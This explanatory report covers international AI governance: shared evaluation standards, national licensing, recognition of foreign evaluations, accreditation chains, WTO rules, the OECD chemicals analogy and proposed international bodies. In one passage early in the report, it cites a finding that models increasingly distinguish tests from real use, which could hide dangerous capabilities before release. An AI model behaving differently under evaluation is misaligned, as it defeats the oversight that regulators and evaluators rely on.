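# Layered International AI Governance and the Mutual Recognition of Evaluations

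## International standards, national licences and model evaluations

In layered governance of artificial intelligence (AI), countries agree on standards together and each country's own authorities apply them. Many proposals for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, take this form. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put the cut-off for frontier models at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art.

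*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for an international layer. People can use an AI product, or suffer from its misuse, in a country whose government had no part in regulating it. Developers may also be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. The paper listed functions that international bodies might perform, including setting safety standards, helping countries to implement them, and monitoring compliance through audits, evaluations, certificates and licences. It left open which organisation should do which. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) made a more specific proposal, in which national governments regulate AI and an international body certifies that each government's regime meets the standard.

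This division of work leaves unsettled what happens when a developer passes the required tests in one country and then wants to sell the same model in another. The second country's authority can accept the results or ask the developer to test the model again.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems that a computer can mark. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output past the model's safeguards.

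The result of a model evaluation depends heavily on the set-up. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, an evaluator has to choose the model version, the software tools it may use, the number of attempts and the computing power for each, and decide what counts as a break-in. Part of this work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. If the elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect the evaluator's effort more than the model's limits.

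*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes AI evaluation as an immature field. It recommends that every evaluation report document the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria, and state the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release.

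### From a result to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". Risk is the likelihood and severity of a harm, and both depend on things outside the test, such as who will have access to the model and which safeguards surround it. Somebody has to judge the risk and then decide what to do.

Developers usually set thresholds in advance to help them decide how to respond to test results. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, for example, the developer applies stronger security and monitoring. In the company policies that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "high" rating meant that Meta would not release the model, that OpenAI had to add security controls and safeguards, and that Microsoft had to carry out further review and mitigation. The companies also define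 the rating differently, so the same test result could have quite different consequences at each of them.

Decisions often have to rest on inconclusive evidence. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards as a precaution because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that the danger was real. Another decision-maker with the same results could have delayed release or released the models without the additional safeguards.

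A government can similarly use evaluations to decide whether a developer may release a model, must add safeguards or must stop. An evaluation designed to inform one authority's decision may not give another authority the information it needs. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises advice on this from France's national institute for AI evaluation, which recommends that evaluators first settle what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

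### Who runs evaluations

The evaluator is the body that runs the evaluation. Three kinds of body do this work at present.

Developers test their own models and have full access to them, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue for outside checks.

Private evaluators include companies and non-profit organisations. Most of their assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access normally do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Demand for such evaluators is about to grow. Six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor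 model safety’*.

Government institutes are the newest group. The UK and the US set up the first two in 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that now have one or a similar body. They generally need developers' agreement to get access to models. The US institute, CAISI, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

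A government institute can test models without having any power over their release. The UK's AISI states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the government, but stopping a release would require another body's legal authority.

### The layers, and one developer's case

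In each layer of the arrangement, a particular body does a particular job. The layers are easiest to tell apart in a concrete case.

A developer in country A has built a new frontier model and holds a licence for it there. A licence is the permission a developer needs from a national authority to train, release or sell a model in that country. The authority in A granted the licence after reading an evaluation by a laboratory in A. The developer now wants to release the model unchanged in countries B, C and D. All four countries have signed up to a shared standard, which is a requirement or test method that several countries have agreed to apply.

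| Layer | What happens there | In country A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Several countries agree on a requirement or test method | A, B, C and D agree how to test whether a model helps people to make biological weapons |
| National law | A legislature gives the standard legal force, with or without changes | A's parliament makes the test compulsory before release |
| Licence or supervisory decision | An authority applies the law to one developer or model | A's regulator reads the results and permits release |
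| Evaluator | A developer, private firm or government institute runs the test | A private laboratory tests the model and writes a report |
| Body that vouches for the evaluator | An authoritative body confirms that the evaluator is competent and impartial | A's accreditation body has approved the laboratory |

Real systems do not always match the table. A country may supervise developers without licensing them, so that a developer can release a model without waiting for permission and the authority steps in if it finds a problem. The order of the upper layers can also change. Under the European Union's product rules, lawmakers write the legal requirement first, and standards then show how a company can meet it. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that other jurisdictions have similar but less formal arrangements.

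One government can also occupy several layers at once. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, independent organisations would do the testing. A foreign authority deciding whether to recognise an evaluation would therefore be assessing another state's work under the SAFE AI Act, but a private laboratory's report under the other two.

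The bottom layer is the least developed. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, and above it an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Singapore already runs an accreditation programme for private testers of AI systems, as Tanner and colleagues note.

The layers matter to the developer in the example because B could accept some things from A but not others. For example, it could trust the laboratory's results but still insist on issuing its own licence. Recognition is the general term for when one country accepts, for its own legal purposes, an evaluation or decision made under another's authority.

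The example also assumes that A allows the model to be released abroad and that foreign evaluators can examine it if they wish. Neither is certain. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Until then, the developer's own government had restricted release abroad, regardless of foreign regulators' views. The US administration had also asked developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While such a request stands, a foreign authority that wants to run its own tests before release may not have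 access to the model.

### Fragmentation, and how to observe it

Fragmentation here means a state in which authorities repeat or disregard each other's evaluations at borders although they share the standards. Three quantities make it observable:

- the share of foreign evaluation results that authorities accept;
- the number of tests that developers or authorities have to repeat;
- how often authorities reach different decisions on the same evidence.

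Suppose the evaluation in country A consists of 20 tests. B accepts all 20 results, C accepts 12 and repeats the other 8 tests, and D accepts none and repeats all 20. Together, B, C and D accept 32 of a possible 60 results, or 53%, and repeat 28 tests. If the repeated tests give the same results as before, and A, B and C permit release while D refuses, then D disagrees with each of the other three authorities, which is half of the six possible pairs.

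No single number is enough. If D ignored the report from A and refused release without testing anything, the count of repeated tests would fall from 28 to 8, but the developer would be no better off. A repeated test may also be useful, because it may catch a mistake by the laboratory in A or cover a language spoken only in D. Anyone counting repeats therefore needs to record the reason for each.

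The disagreement between decisions needs the most care, because it may have nothing to do with fragmentation. D's law may allow less risk than A's, so D's regulator could accept every result from A and still refuse the model because it exceeds D's legal limit. That refusal reflects a difference in law, not a failure to recognise the evaluation. If D applies the same limit as A to the same results and still refuses, however, the shared standard is not producing shared decisions. Only this second kind of refusal belongs in the count.

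Tanner and colleagues summarise, without naming the speakers, an April 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a dialogue on AI policy. One participant said the realistic aim for national laws is compatibility, in which distinct rules coexist and preserve differences of policy. Another distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when countries move in the same direction at different speeds. If C has not yet put the shared standard into law, its repeated tests may be a transitional stage that ends in a year or two. Some participants also said that reconciling overlapping obligations burdens smaller organisations most. The discussion raised the risk that harmonised rules drift towards the lowest common denominator, which is another reason not to judge success by how uniform the rules are.

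Evaluations can converge while laws do not. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that if the evaluations underlying different regulatory approaches vary little, companies can operate across borders at lower cost, even when one country requires the evaluation and another leaves it voluntary.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Shared standards are incomplete, and few countries require a licence for a frontier model. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies commit to establishing a common framework for evaluation, so they do not yet have one. An international network of government institutes, with ten members, has completed its first guidance on evaluation practice, according to AISI. The UK and Canada have agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada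 renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In the US, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The federal government reviews models before release under a framework that it calls voluntary, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts in July about whether it is. All three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would create a full licence, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Until more licences exist, an authority in the position of B, C or D will seldom have to make a formal decision about a foreign evaluation, and there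 will be little fragmentation to count.

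## What it means to recognise another country's evaluation

When the regulator in country B has to decide about a model that country A has already licensed, it has options besides accepting all of country A's evaluation or ignoring it. For example, it could read the report for background, or accept the test results and draw its own conclusions from them. The table lists six forms of recognition, from weakest to strongest.

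| Form | What B gives up | What B can still refuse | How B can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A's report | Nothing | Everything | No step needed |
| Relying on A's assessment as evidence | Some of its own checking | Any finding, and the licence | Case by case |
| Accepting A's test data | The right to have the same test repeated | A's interpretation of the data, and the licence | By leaving the agreement, or for a single test by showing that the laboratory broke the agreed method |
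| Accepting reports from named evaluators in A | Its own check that the model meets the requirement | Reports from other evaluators, and the licence on other grounds | By taking an evaluator off the list |
| Treating A's rules as equivalent | The use of its own rules within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope | By revoking the finding |
| Accepting A's licence | The decision about the model | Usually only what an emergency clause allows | By suspending or ending the agreement |

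### From reading a report to accepting a licence

Reading a foreign report hardly counts as recognition, because it has no legal effect in country B. It can still save work. If the laboratory in country A found that the model's safeguards failed in one language, B's testers can test that language first.

Reliance means using another authority's assessment as evidence while still making one's own decision. Suppose again that the laboratory in A ran 20 tests. B's regulator might ask the laboratory about all of them, repeat two that it finds doubtful and rely on the other 18. It would have no independent check on those 18, and it would remain responsible for the licence if one of them was wrong. B can stop relying on A at any time, although a developer might challenge the change if B's law requires regulators to treat similar applications alike.

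If B recognises test data from A, it commits in advance to accepting the results. If the laboratory in A reports that a model completed 6 of the 15 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, B must accept that figure and cannot order the same test again. B can still decide that six steps is too many, ask for a different test or refuse the licence.

When country B accepts reports from named evaluators in country A, it accepts their measurements and also their conclusion that a model meets a requirement, which B does not check again. The requirement is often B's own, so an evaluator in A has to learn B's rules. B can keep a list of evaluators it trusts, or let A's government propose them and reserve the right to object. Either way, B can drop one careless evaluator without ending the arrangement. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act provides for this form of recognition.

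Equivalence is a country's finding, usually unilateral and revocable, that another country's rules achieve the same result as its own. Country B might require outside attackers to test a developer's security once a year, while country A requires the developer to monitor its systems continuously. If B finds that both rules protect the model equally well, a developer that complies with A's rule does not also have to comply with B's. A could later weaken its rule or stop enforcing it, so B has to keep checking both the rule and its enforcement.

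If B accepts A's licence outright, permission to release the model in A also applies in B, and B's regulator makes no decision unless something goes wrong. This is the only form that necessarily replaces B's licence, although B may also choose to waive its licence if it finds A's rules equivalent. Under the other four forms, B can keep its licensing system and still recognise much of the work done in A. Many arrangements, including those for medicines, medical devices and IT security, combine several forms.

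### The same rules, or acceptance of different ones

Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rules. Recognition can exist with or without common rules. Two countries could have identical requirements and still test every model twice because neither accepts the other's results.

Countries with quite different rules can also recognise each other's products. The best-known case concerns cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur that did not meet German standards. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep it off its market, because a label would protect German consumers with less harm to trade. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, use the case to show how a court can impose recognition without either country adopting the other's rules.

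Nicolaidis and Shaffer separate the content of rules from the work of checking that products comply. Countries can deal with differences in content through harmonisation, recognition or a mixture of the two. For compliance, each country must either check products itself or accept other countries' checks, unless they set up a world enforcement agency, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer consider unlikely.

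This matters for layered governance because a shared standard settles only the content. But it does make it easier for B to accept a test done in A. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that officials find it easier to trust foreign checks when both sides work to familiar standards.

Under what the European Commission calls a "traditional" mutual recognition agreement for industrial goods, each country keeps its own standards, and laboratories in the exporting country test products against the importing country's standards. Laboratories therefore have to learn two sets of requirements, and companies may have to pay for two sets of tests and sometimes for separate production lines. In 2004, after seven years of such an agreement with the US, the Commission concluded that the traditional form was unattainable. It preferred "enhanced" agreements, in which the two sides' standards are equivalent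 or, preferably, the same.

By that measure, countries that start with a shared standard for AI evaluations have already done some of the hardest work. The comparison is limited because the Commission was writing about manufactured products, whose tests were much more settled than tests for frontier models are now.

### Mutual, unilateral and managed recognition

Country B can recognise country A's evaluations without asking for anything in return. Unilateral recognition is quick to set up and easy to revoke, but it doesn't help developers in B sell their models in A.

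Mutual recognition adds a reciprocal commitment from the other country. Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, describes it as each regulator accepting the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own. A firm can then enter the other market without meeting all of that market's requirements. This definition covers the stronger forms in the table, but countries can also agree to something more modest, such as exchanging test data.

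Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that mutual recognition is always "managed". The importing country hands some of its authority to the exporting country, but only on agreed conditions, and the two sides first have to settle which differences between their systems they can live with. In the case of AI evaluations, B might ask for:

- a scope limited to certain risks, such as cyberattacks;
- access to the full test records as well as the summary;
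- prompt notice if the laboratory discovers an error or the developer changes the model;
- the right to visit laboratories in A;
- a way to suspend recognition while the two sides investigate a problem.

Settling these conditions is partly political. Nicolaidis and Shaffer give the example of a proposed EU directive that would have let service providers work across the Union under their home country's rules. Opponents from across the political spectrum saw it as a threat to social and economic order in the countries receiving the services. If EU members, with a common court and a large body of shared law, found that hard to accept, countries without such ties are likely to be more cautious.

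One cautious approach is to put a time limit on a recognition agreement. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* describes an arrangement between the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Australia that ran for a limited period and included renegotiation clauses. A similar limit would suit AI evaluations, because a test that is adequate for this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

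### What Article 6 of the WTO agreement requires

Most countries already have a general duty to consider foreign test results under Article 6 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The article covers the results of "conformity assessment procedures", which include testing, inspection and other ways of checking that a product meets a requirement.

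The article combines duties with encouragements. With respect to their central government bodies, members must:

- ensure, "whenever possible", that those bodies accept results from other members, even if the foreign procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give an equivalent assurance of conformity;
- design their own procedures so that, as far as practicable, they can accept such results;
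- take accreditation into account as an indication that a foreign evaluator is competent, if it shows compliance with relevant international guides.

Article 6 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, but does not require them to conclude one. It also encourages them to let foreign evaluators take part in their procedures on equal terms.

The condition in the first duty gives the importing country, B, a lot of discretion. B has to be satisfied, and it can first ask for consultations about the competence of A's laboratories. The two countries may also agree that B will accept results only from designated laboratories.

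The assurance must also concern B's rules. A licence granted under A's law shows that a model meets B's requirements only if they are the same as A's. The developer therefore has a stronger case under Article 6 for results that relate to the shared standard than for the licence as a whole. A's rules themselves fall under Article 2.7, under which members need only give "positive consideration" to treating them as equivalent.

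The committee that oversees the agreement lists several ways members can meet these duties, including mutual recognition agreements, accreditation, government designation of evaluators, unilateral recognition and suppliers' own declarations (reproduced in WTO, 2014). Accepting a supplier's declaration would correspond to accepting a developer's own evaluation.

Two limits make the article a weak basis for recognising AI evaluations. The agreement covers products but not services, and a model used over the internet may well count as a service. Its preamble also recognises that countries may take measures necessary to protect their essential security. A government that wants to run its own tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would probably rely on security grounds. B could therefore repeat A's tests without clearly breaking WTO law, although refusing even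 to look at A's results would be harder to defend.

### How B can trust a laboratory it has never visited

B's regulator cannot inspect every laboratory in the world. In many industries, accreditation bodies do part of this work by vouching for evaluators. Their assurance reaches B through a chain of checks:

1. The laboratory in A applies for accreditation for particular kinds of test. It has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories.
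2. A's accreditation body assesses the laboratory and accredits it for the tests that it can carry out properly.
3. Experts from accreditation bodies in other countries assess A's accreditation body in turn, using another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. This is called peer assessment.
4. If A's accreditation body passes, it signs a multilateral recognition arrangement. The signatories treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable.

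A regional stage usually comes between the last two steps. The US accreditation body ANAB, for example, has signed the global arrangement and those of the regional groups for the Americas and the Asia-Pacific, according to its *International Recognition*. The regional groups have to pass checks too. Until this year, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of two world bodies in the field, evaluated them every four years, according to its *Association Members*.

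Suppose the laboratory in A is accredited for a benchmark that measures whether models can find software flaws. B's regulator can check that the accreditation covers this benchmark and that A's accreditation body has signed the global arrangement. It then has good reason to believe that the laboratory can run the test competently. The regulator still does not know whether the benchmark is a good measure of danger, or whether the laboratory made a mistake this time. It also cannot use the accreditation for the benchmark to judge the quality of a red-teaming report from the same laboratory.

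The chain also has no automatic legal effect in B. The signatories are accreditation bodies, and B's regulator has to accept an accredited report only if B's law or a treaty requires it. The other former world body, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), made the stronger claim, in the heading of *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, that the WTO agreement "recognises" ILAC's own arrangement. But the article of the agreement quoted there mentions accreditation only as one way of verifying that an evaluator is competent.

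### The merger of the two world bodies

On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of IAF and ILAC, and it now maintains the global recognition arrangement. Its remit includes laboratories, inspection bodies and certification bodies, according to *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), a notice from NATA, Australia's accreditation body.

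The merger had been in preparation since 2019, and the members of both organisations endorsed it in October 2024, according to the IAF. Singapore's accreditation council, SAC, assured accredited laboratories that their existing accreditations would remain valid during the transition. Some of the new organisation's rules were still under discussion in the spring. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, which sent observers to the April meeting, reported that the European group of accreditation bodies had proposed changes to the statutes and that a vote was due on 18 June (DAkkS, 2026).

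The merger of ILAC and IAF makes the system simpler for AI regulators. One evaluator might test models in a laboratory, while another certifies that a developer manages risk properly. Previously, a regulator that received both reports had to rely on ILAC's arrangement for the laboratory and IAF's for the certifier, but now it can rely on one arrangement for both.

The International Forum for Accreditation has a similar name to the former IAF but is a separate organisation. It maintains its own multilateral recognition arrangement, which competes with Global ACI's, but the two organisations do not have the same standing. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the intergovernmental bureau for measurement standards, describes Global ACI as the "single international authority" on accreditation. A country that writes accreditation into its AI law should name the arrangement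 it means. If the law asked only for "internationally recognised" accreditation, developers and regulators could disagree about which organisation's recognition counts.

### Chemicals: accepting the data and keeping the decision

Chemical safety provides the clearest example of a country accepting foreign data without accepting foreign decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical according to the OECD's rules, the other participating countries must accept the data when they assess the chemical. *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), an article from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, emphasises that the OECD Council's decisions on this are legally binding on members.

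The system has two sets of rules for tests. The Test Guidelines describe the methods, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans a study, records it and keeps the evidence, so that an inspector can trace the results years later. Governments wrote the principles after some of them discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies.

Each participating government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and the others check that it does so properly. A team of two or three inspectors from other countries visits each national programme, normally once every ten years, and watches a full inspection. These details come from an OECD question-and-answer document (2015), which also sets out what a country gives up by joining.

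A country that receives a valid study of a chemical cannot ask for the study to be repeated, but it can draw its own conclusions from the results and require further tests if they are confusing or it needs more information. It decides for itself how dangerous the chemical is and whether companies may sell it. Two countries can therefore receive the same study of a pesticide, and one can approve the pesticide while the other bans it.

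The duty to accept data also has clear limits. A country whose inspectors cover only industrial chemicals cannot expect others to accept its data on pesticides. Participants do not have to accept data from a laboratory in a country outside the system, even if inspectors from a participating country have visited the laboratory.

Countries outside the OECD join the OECD system in stages. A new participant first agrees to accept data from the others, which do not yet have to accept its data in return. It sets up an inspection programme, and its officials attend training and observe evaluations elsewhere. Once its programme passes an evaluation, recognition becomes mutual. The early stage is demanding. China, for example, has required companies to do certain environmental and aquatic toxicity studies within the country, and even joining provisionally could conflict with that rule, according to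 JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*.

The OECD's latest estimate, in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), puts the savings at more than €309 million a year. This covers its whole environment, health and safety programme, of which the acceptance of data is a major part. It also includes savings from computer models that replace some tests and from common document formats. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* lists gross savings of €317.87 million and programme costs of €8.835 million. The same analysis found that testing new industrial chemicals needs 32,702 fewer animals each year.

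The estimate depends on assumptions because nobody can observe how many tests companies would have repeated without the system. For industrial chemicals, the OECD assumed that they would have had to repeat 30% of the testing. It estimated that testing a new pesticide ingredient costs €21.5 million, compared with €250,000 for the basic tests on a new industrial chemical, so even a small change in the assumed share of repeated pesticide tests would change the total considerably. But the programme costs so little that even if the OECD had overestimated the savings several times over, they would still exceed its costs.

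A similar system for AI would oblige country B to accept a model's score from country A, but B could still refuse the model. Governments would first need to agree on test methods and set up inspections of the laboratories.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer wants to release one model in ten countries, and a full evaluation costs €2 million.

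| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition: every country requires a full evaluation | 10 × €2 million | €20 million |
| Full recognition: one evaluation counts everywhere | 1 × €2 million | €2 million |
| Partial recognition: each of the other nine countries adds a local test costing €0.6 million | €2 million + 9 × €0.6 million | €7.4 million |

Full recognition saves €18 million. Partial recognition saves €12.6 million, or 70% as much, because the local test costs 30% as much as the full evaluation. The percentage depends only on that relative cost, so it is the same whether the developer enters ten countries or fifty. If the local test cost €1.5 million instead, the total cost would rise to €15.5 million and only a quarter of the saving would remain. A country can therefore insist on some testing of its own without losing most of the benefit, as long as that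 testing costs much less than the full evaluation.

The calculation leaves out the cost of inspecting laboratories and running the arrangement. It also leaves out time, which may matter more to a large developer than a few million euros. If each local test takes three weeks, the nine countries need 27 weeks to test one after another, but only three if they all test at once. The calculation also assumes that the first evaluation is sound. Under full recognition, a mistake in that evaluation goes unchecked in all ten countries.

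The ten countries also have to set up the recognition itself. If each pair signs its own agreement, they need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh country would have to negotiate ten more. Unilateral recognition requires no negotiation, but each country has to assess the nine others, which makes 90 assessments. One common agreement could replace all of these agreements and assessments.

A common agreement can be harder to reach than bilateral ones, because pairs of countries can choose partners they already trust, while a group has to find terms that suit everyone. Europe's version of mutual recognition in finance depends on extensive delegation to supranational institutions, as Verdier observes, and few governments would accept that for frontier AI. The chemicals system has worked with much less delegation. In 2015 it covered 34 OECD members and six other full participants, which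 would otherwise have needed 780 bilateral agreements. Governments could accept a common agreement that large partly because each remained free to decide which chemicals to allow.

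## Four proposals for dividing the work between international and national bodies

The chemicals system depends on an explicit rule that countries accept each other's data. Many proposals for governing AI also combine international standards with national decisions, but few include such a rule.

The designs differ mainly in what the international layer does. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it certify countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), it would monitor AI projects and make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends that private evaluators issue certificates valid in many countries. In the fourth design, national bodies would share methods and reporting formats but otherwise work separately.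 Two papers develop parts of this design. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses cooperation between the EU AI Office and the UK's AISI, and *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for information about AI risks.

The table applies each design to the developer that has a licence in country A and wants to release its model in country B.

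| Design | Who sets the standard | Who evaluates the model | Who decides about release in B | Must B accept A's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | An international organisation, with national regulators | The developer or a third party, under A's supervision | B's regulator, which may admit models only from certified countries | No. The certificate concerns A's system of oversight |
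| Agency and chip controls (Belfield) | An international agency, building on the work of government institutes | Government institutes and other independent evaluators | B's regulator | No, although common methods reduce the need for repeats |
| Certificates valid abroad (Faveri and colleagues) | Standards bodies such as ISO | Accredited private evaluators | B's regulator | Yes, once A and B have signed an agreement, for whatever the certificate covers |
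| Shared methods and formats (Thurnherr and colleagues; Wasi and colleagues) | Standards bodies and national institutes | Developers, auditors and national institutes | B's authority, under its own thresholds | No, but institutes may agree to recognise some results |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would develop standards with national regulators. It would then carry out jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a country's system of oversight meets the shared standards, rather than certifying developers or models. To certify a country, the IAIO would check that the country has put the standards into law and that its regulator can reliably enforce them. It would probably also check whether the oversight system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as international audits of financial-crime rules do.

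Member countries would import an AI product only if every country in its AI supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries. If D lost its certificate, for example, its developers could no longer sell their models in A, B or C, and its data centres might no longer receive new chips. Even if D regained its certificate, exporters could still refuse to supply chips for other reasons.

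International agreements are often weakly enforced because each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could make enforcement a condition of certification. B would have to write the trade restrictions into law and would risk losing its own certificate if it kept trading with D. Governments that wanted to spare D would have to organise a rule change. This stricter version would be harder to launch, and if one large market left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

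The IAIO's standards could require each country to license:

- frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training);
- companies that train models above a computing threshold;
- data centres with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips, which could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers.

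The threshold for models is low by later standards. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times that threshold, and describes 10²⁶ as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. GPT-4 would have needed a licence under the lower threshold but not the higher one. A shared standard has to set such thresholds and be updated as training becomes more efficient.

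Before training a model above the threshold, the developer would tell its regulator about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator could check that the training took place on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would control access to the model and could require security measures.

None of this obliges B to accept A's evaluation. Trager and colleagues' list of what member states would do includes regulating their own firms, giving the IAIO information about their regulation, and restricting imports and exports, but not accepting each other's evaluations. A's certificate shows that A's law contains the agreed test for help with biological weapons and that A's regulator can enforce it, but not whether the laboratory in A tested this particular model well. B could repeat all 20 tests and remain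 certified.

The proposal can also be read more generously, as letting B license only its own developers and admit any model from a certified country. A's licence would then in practice be enough for B as well, which would be the strongest form of recognition. This reading fits the idea that certified countries trade freely with each other, but certification is only a minimum condition for imports, and the import rule doesn't stop B from asking for more. A treaty based on the proposal would have to say which regulator decides about an imported model.

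Countries without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms, but would impose any penalties themselves. If A did this, B might trust the findings about A's developer more readily, because they would come from an organisation that B belongs to and that applies similar standards everywhere. B would still have no duty to accept them. Trager and colleagues also expect that some leading countries may want to check foreign firms and regulators themselves, especially where they have technical knowledge they do not wish to share. These countries could make such checks a condition of trade. This would be controversial and could make certification less attractive, because a certificate alone would no longer give access to their markets.

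### An agency that monitors projects

Belfield starts with national regulation and adds the international layer later. Each country would gradually introduce risk assessments before large training runs, stricter security, usage reports from data centres and, finally, a "release gate". At the gate, the regulator would use independent evaluations to decide whether the developer may release the model. If the results were not good enough, it could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

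An International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then bring the national systems closer together. It would set common safeguards, monitor compliance, and promote research and wider access to AI. The IAIO would mainly check countries, while the IAIA would check companies and facilities such as data centres. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

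The safeguards would develop from the work of government institutes. If the institutes in A, B, C and D agreed on steps for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, and each country wrote those steps into its rules, the countries would have a common standard that the agency could later take over. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised. Remote checks of data centres could follow, and eventually inspections. This could take a long time. The IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model for inspections.

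Much of the monitoring concerns computing power, which gives B little information about what a model can do. In one remote check, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chips are computing. B could therefore be fairly confident that nobody in A is secretly training a frontier model and still not know whether A's evaluation of the licensed model was sound.

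Countries would comply to keep their supply of chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. Stockpiling would not protect a country for long, because companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. Production also depends on firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could make the agreement work. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield estimates that only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced.

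Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Export controls encourage smuggling and the development of rival supply chains, and countries without access may resent the divide, as some do in the nuclear case. The plan also assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous, concentrated computing power. Withholding chips would have less effect if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, removed that need.

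The chip agreement would penalise a country that tested too little, but not one that repeated everyone else's tests. Belfield still expects harmonised methods to reduce repetition, because developers do not want many rounds of evaluation that produce the same evidence. The institutes might also specialise, with one working on biological risks and another on how models function internally. Some recognition would then be hard to avoid, because if only A's institute had a good biological test, the other countries would have to rely on its results or do without. But none of the five phases in the plan for the agency would require countries to recognise each other's results.

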